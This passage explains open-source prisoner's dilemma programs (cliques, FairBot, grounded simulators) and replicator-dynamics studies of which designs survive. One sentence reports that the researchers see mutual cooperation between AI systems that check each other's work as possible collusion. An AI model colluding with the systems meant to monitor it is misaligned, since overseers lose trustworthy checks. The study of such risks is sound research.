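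In a population made up only of cliques, FairBots and DefectBots, a program's average payoff is 1 plus twice the share of the population it cooperates with. A clique member therefore averages more than a FairBot if its clique outnumbers the FairBots, even if the clique is far from a majority. With 20% of the population in the clique, 10% FairBots and 70% DefectBots, a clique member averages 1.4 and a FairBot 1.2.

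CooperateBots also help the clique, because clique members score 4 against them while FairBots score 3. In a population of 40% clique members, 45% FairBots and 15% CooperateBots, clique members average 2.25 and FairBots 2.2, even though there are fewer clique members than FairBots.

### The stability objection

One objection to FairBot is that a population of FairBots can change without lowering anyone's payoff. A player who switches to CooperateBot still gets 3, so the number of CooperateBots may grow by chance. If everyone belongs to one clique, however, changing a single character of a member's program lowers its payoff from 3 to 1, so the change doesn't spread.

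DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots and FairBots once CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of it. With 70% CooperateBots and 30% FairBots, a DefectBot averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, while the others get about 3. According to the objection, the population then ends in mutual defection. Grounded simulators have the same weakness. At ε = 0.1, DefectBot can invade when CooperateBots exceed about 63%.

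PrudentBot offers some protection because it gets 3 from FairBots and 4 from CooperateBots, so it gains from CooperateBots long before DefectBot does. But once the CooperateBots are gone, PrudentBot and FairBot earn the same, so the number of PrudentBots may fall again by chance.

Even without PrudentBot, the invasion need not end in defection. In replicator dynamics, a standard population model, a program's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Suppose the population starts with 90% CooperateBots, 9% FairBots and 1% DefectBots. Under these payoffs, the DefectBots at first spread by exploiting the CooperateBots, and reach about 71% of the population. By then, few CooperateBots are left to exploit, while the FairBots still get 3 from one another and from the remaining CooperateBots, so the FairBots overtake the DefectBots. The population ends with about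 94% FairBots, 6% CooperateBots and almost no DefectBots.

This recovery requires some FairBots to survive until the DefectBots arrive. In a small population, the FairBots might all disappear by chance, and DefectBots would then replace the CooperateBots. A single new FairBot would get 1 against every DefectBot, the same as DefectBots get against each other, so it would do better than they do only after a second FairBot appeared.

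### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to study a larger set of programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot, EBot, FairBot and CUPOD. In their game, a program gets 2 for mutual cooperation, −1 for cooperating with a defector, 3 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for mutual defection. Each payoff is 1 less than the corresponding payoff used here. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff changes neither the equilibria nor the replicator dynamics, so their results also apply here.

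The study first calculated every equilibrium in which the players choose among these eight programs, possibly at random. There are 21 "extreme" equilibria, from which all the others can be mixed. The extreme equilibria form three groups, shown here with their payoffs. Within a group, each player can use any of the listed strategies.

| Group | Strategies | Extreme equilibria | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
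|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | FairBot; 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 FairBot; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 FairBot; 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 FairBot | 16 | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1 | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot; 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 4 | 0% | 0 |

The fully cooperative strategies play CooperateBot with probability at most two thirds, the same limit as in the stability objection. Above that limit, an opponent would gain by switching to DefectBot. TitForTatBot has a similar limit because OBot exploits it. FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with probability at least one ninth.

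Duclaux and colleagues then drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every mix of the eight programs equally likely. All 1,000 reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. FairBot survived every time, with a final share of at least 15%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 populations, and FairBot was the only survivor in eight.

Adding hostile programs changed this slightly. With CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot in the library, 97.5% of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and 23 were still defecting when the simulation ended. DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except an exact copy of FairBot, so it rewards DefectBot and punishes FairBot. When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and DIMDID, every population cooperated again. DupocTrollBot cooperates with CIMCIC, which survived alongside FairBot in every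 population.

The results so far assume that FairBot can't find the proofs it needs in its two open cells, against DBot and EBot. If it can, it cooperates with both programs and gets less from them than it would by defecting. Under that assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end. FairBot recovers very slowly when it is rare among DefectBots and OBots, since it gains only from meeting another FairBot.

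In a further experiment, each program received only a list of possible opponents with their probabilities. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would normally cooperate with reached a set threshold. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes. With a threshold of 80%, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a transparency of 48%, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 100%, full cooperation required complete transparency.

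Duclaux and colleagues have AI systems that check one another's work in mind, and they read mutual cooperation between such systems as possible collusion.

### Limits of the population study

The simulations contain no random changes to programs, so they don't test the stability objection directly. Once only FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot remain, all three earn the same and their shares stop changing. The study shows that many different populations reach full cooperation, but not that they would stay there if programs kept changing randomly.

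Duclaux and colleagues also chose the library by hand. They point out that adding a program that always does worse than another leaves the equilibria unchanged, but their results with the hostile programs show that other additions can matter. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) instead uses a library of programs written by language models. It groups the agents into three types, takes the average payoff of each type against each other type, and uses these averages to map how different mixes of the types would change under replicator dynamics.

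The library's eight programs include neither a clique program nor a grounded simulator. A clique program would be an important addition. In a population of only FairBots and one clique, whichever group starts out larger takes over. Everyone ends up cooperating in either case, so adding the clique might change which program survives without reducing cooperation in the end.

Computing time is also missing, and including it could reverse the result. Suppose FairBot loses 0.1 per match for the time it spends computing, while CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing. Using the payoffs from the start of this section, FairBots then earn 2.9 from one another, while a CooperateBot among them earns 3. CooperateBots therefore spread, and DefectBots can spread after them. Once nearly everyone else is a DefectBot, FairBots can recover only if they still make up more than 5% of the population, because their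 gains from meeting one another must outweigh the 0.1 they lose in every match. Under these assumptions, replicator dynamics with the three programs leads from almost any starting mix to a population of DefectBots. A clique is much less vulnerable, since comparing two texts takes very little computing time and a CooperateBot gets 0 from every member.

### When the opponent's design is unknown

An unknown opponent may not be any of the three designs in the first table. The next table gives those designs' average payoffs against other programs, again with ε = 0.1, and with equal budgets for FairBot and CUPOD. The figures follow from the programs' definitions and the outcomes in earlier sections.

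| Opponent | Clique program | FairBot | Grounded simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Program that tosses a fair coin | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| TitForTatBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| OBot | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| EBot | 1 | 4, or 3 if its proof fits | 2.79 |
| DBot | 4 | 4, or 3 if its proof fits | 2.79 |

Programs that act at random belong in the table because they have done well in practice. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports on a contest with 21 entries, some of them fairly intricate. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and acted randomly, and the winner defected more often than it cooperated. However, few programs in that contest reliably rewarded cooperation. Against a working FairBot, a program that tosses a fair coin averages only 0.5, because FairBot can't prove that the program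 will cooperate and therefore defects.

A clique program makes the most sense when the players can talk beforehand, or when one person controls several entries. Filan described a tournament in which each entrant could submit up to three programs and people could bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit one main program and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else. Without such an arrangement, a clique program's author has to guess which text others will use. An author who guesses wrong loses 2 points against every FairBot and 1.7 against every grounded simulator.

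A group that can agree on a text could choose a program that cooperates with exact copies and otherwise applies FairBot's test. Members would recognise one another as quickly as with an ordinary clique program, and would also get 3 from FairBots and grounded simulators. Against CooperateBot they would get 1 point less than an ordinary clique program would, and they would still defect against other cliques.

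FairBot has the best payoffs overall in the table, and no opponent can exploit it. But it gets those payoffs only if its search finds a proof whenever one exists. Filan pointed out that a complicated program is harder for others to prove things about, so an author who expects to meet proof searchers should keep the code simple. He added that authors may also need to agree on a proof system, because an opponent using a weaker system could have trouble proving what a program with a stronger one will do.

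The grounded simulator needs no proofs, so it can cooperate with programs that are too complicated for FairBot to analyse. Its author doesn't have to agree with anyone else on a text, a proof system or even a value of ε. But it loses a little against DefectBot and cliques, and more against programs that act randomly. It also needs an average of ten calls to cooperate with a copy of itself, and it has to wait for slow opponents, which could be disastrous in a tournament with a time limit.

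Extra checks can reduce some of these drawbacks. Oesterheld suggested that the simulator could first check whether its opponent ignores the other program's code, and defect if that opponent would cooperate anyway. This would raise the simulator's payoff against CooperateBot from 3 to 4, though he regarded such checks as tricks rather than a satisfying solution. Filan suggested comparing the two programs' texts first and cooperating at once if they match. Exact copies would then need no simulations, but a version with one extra space would still need about ten calls.
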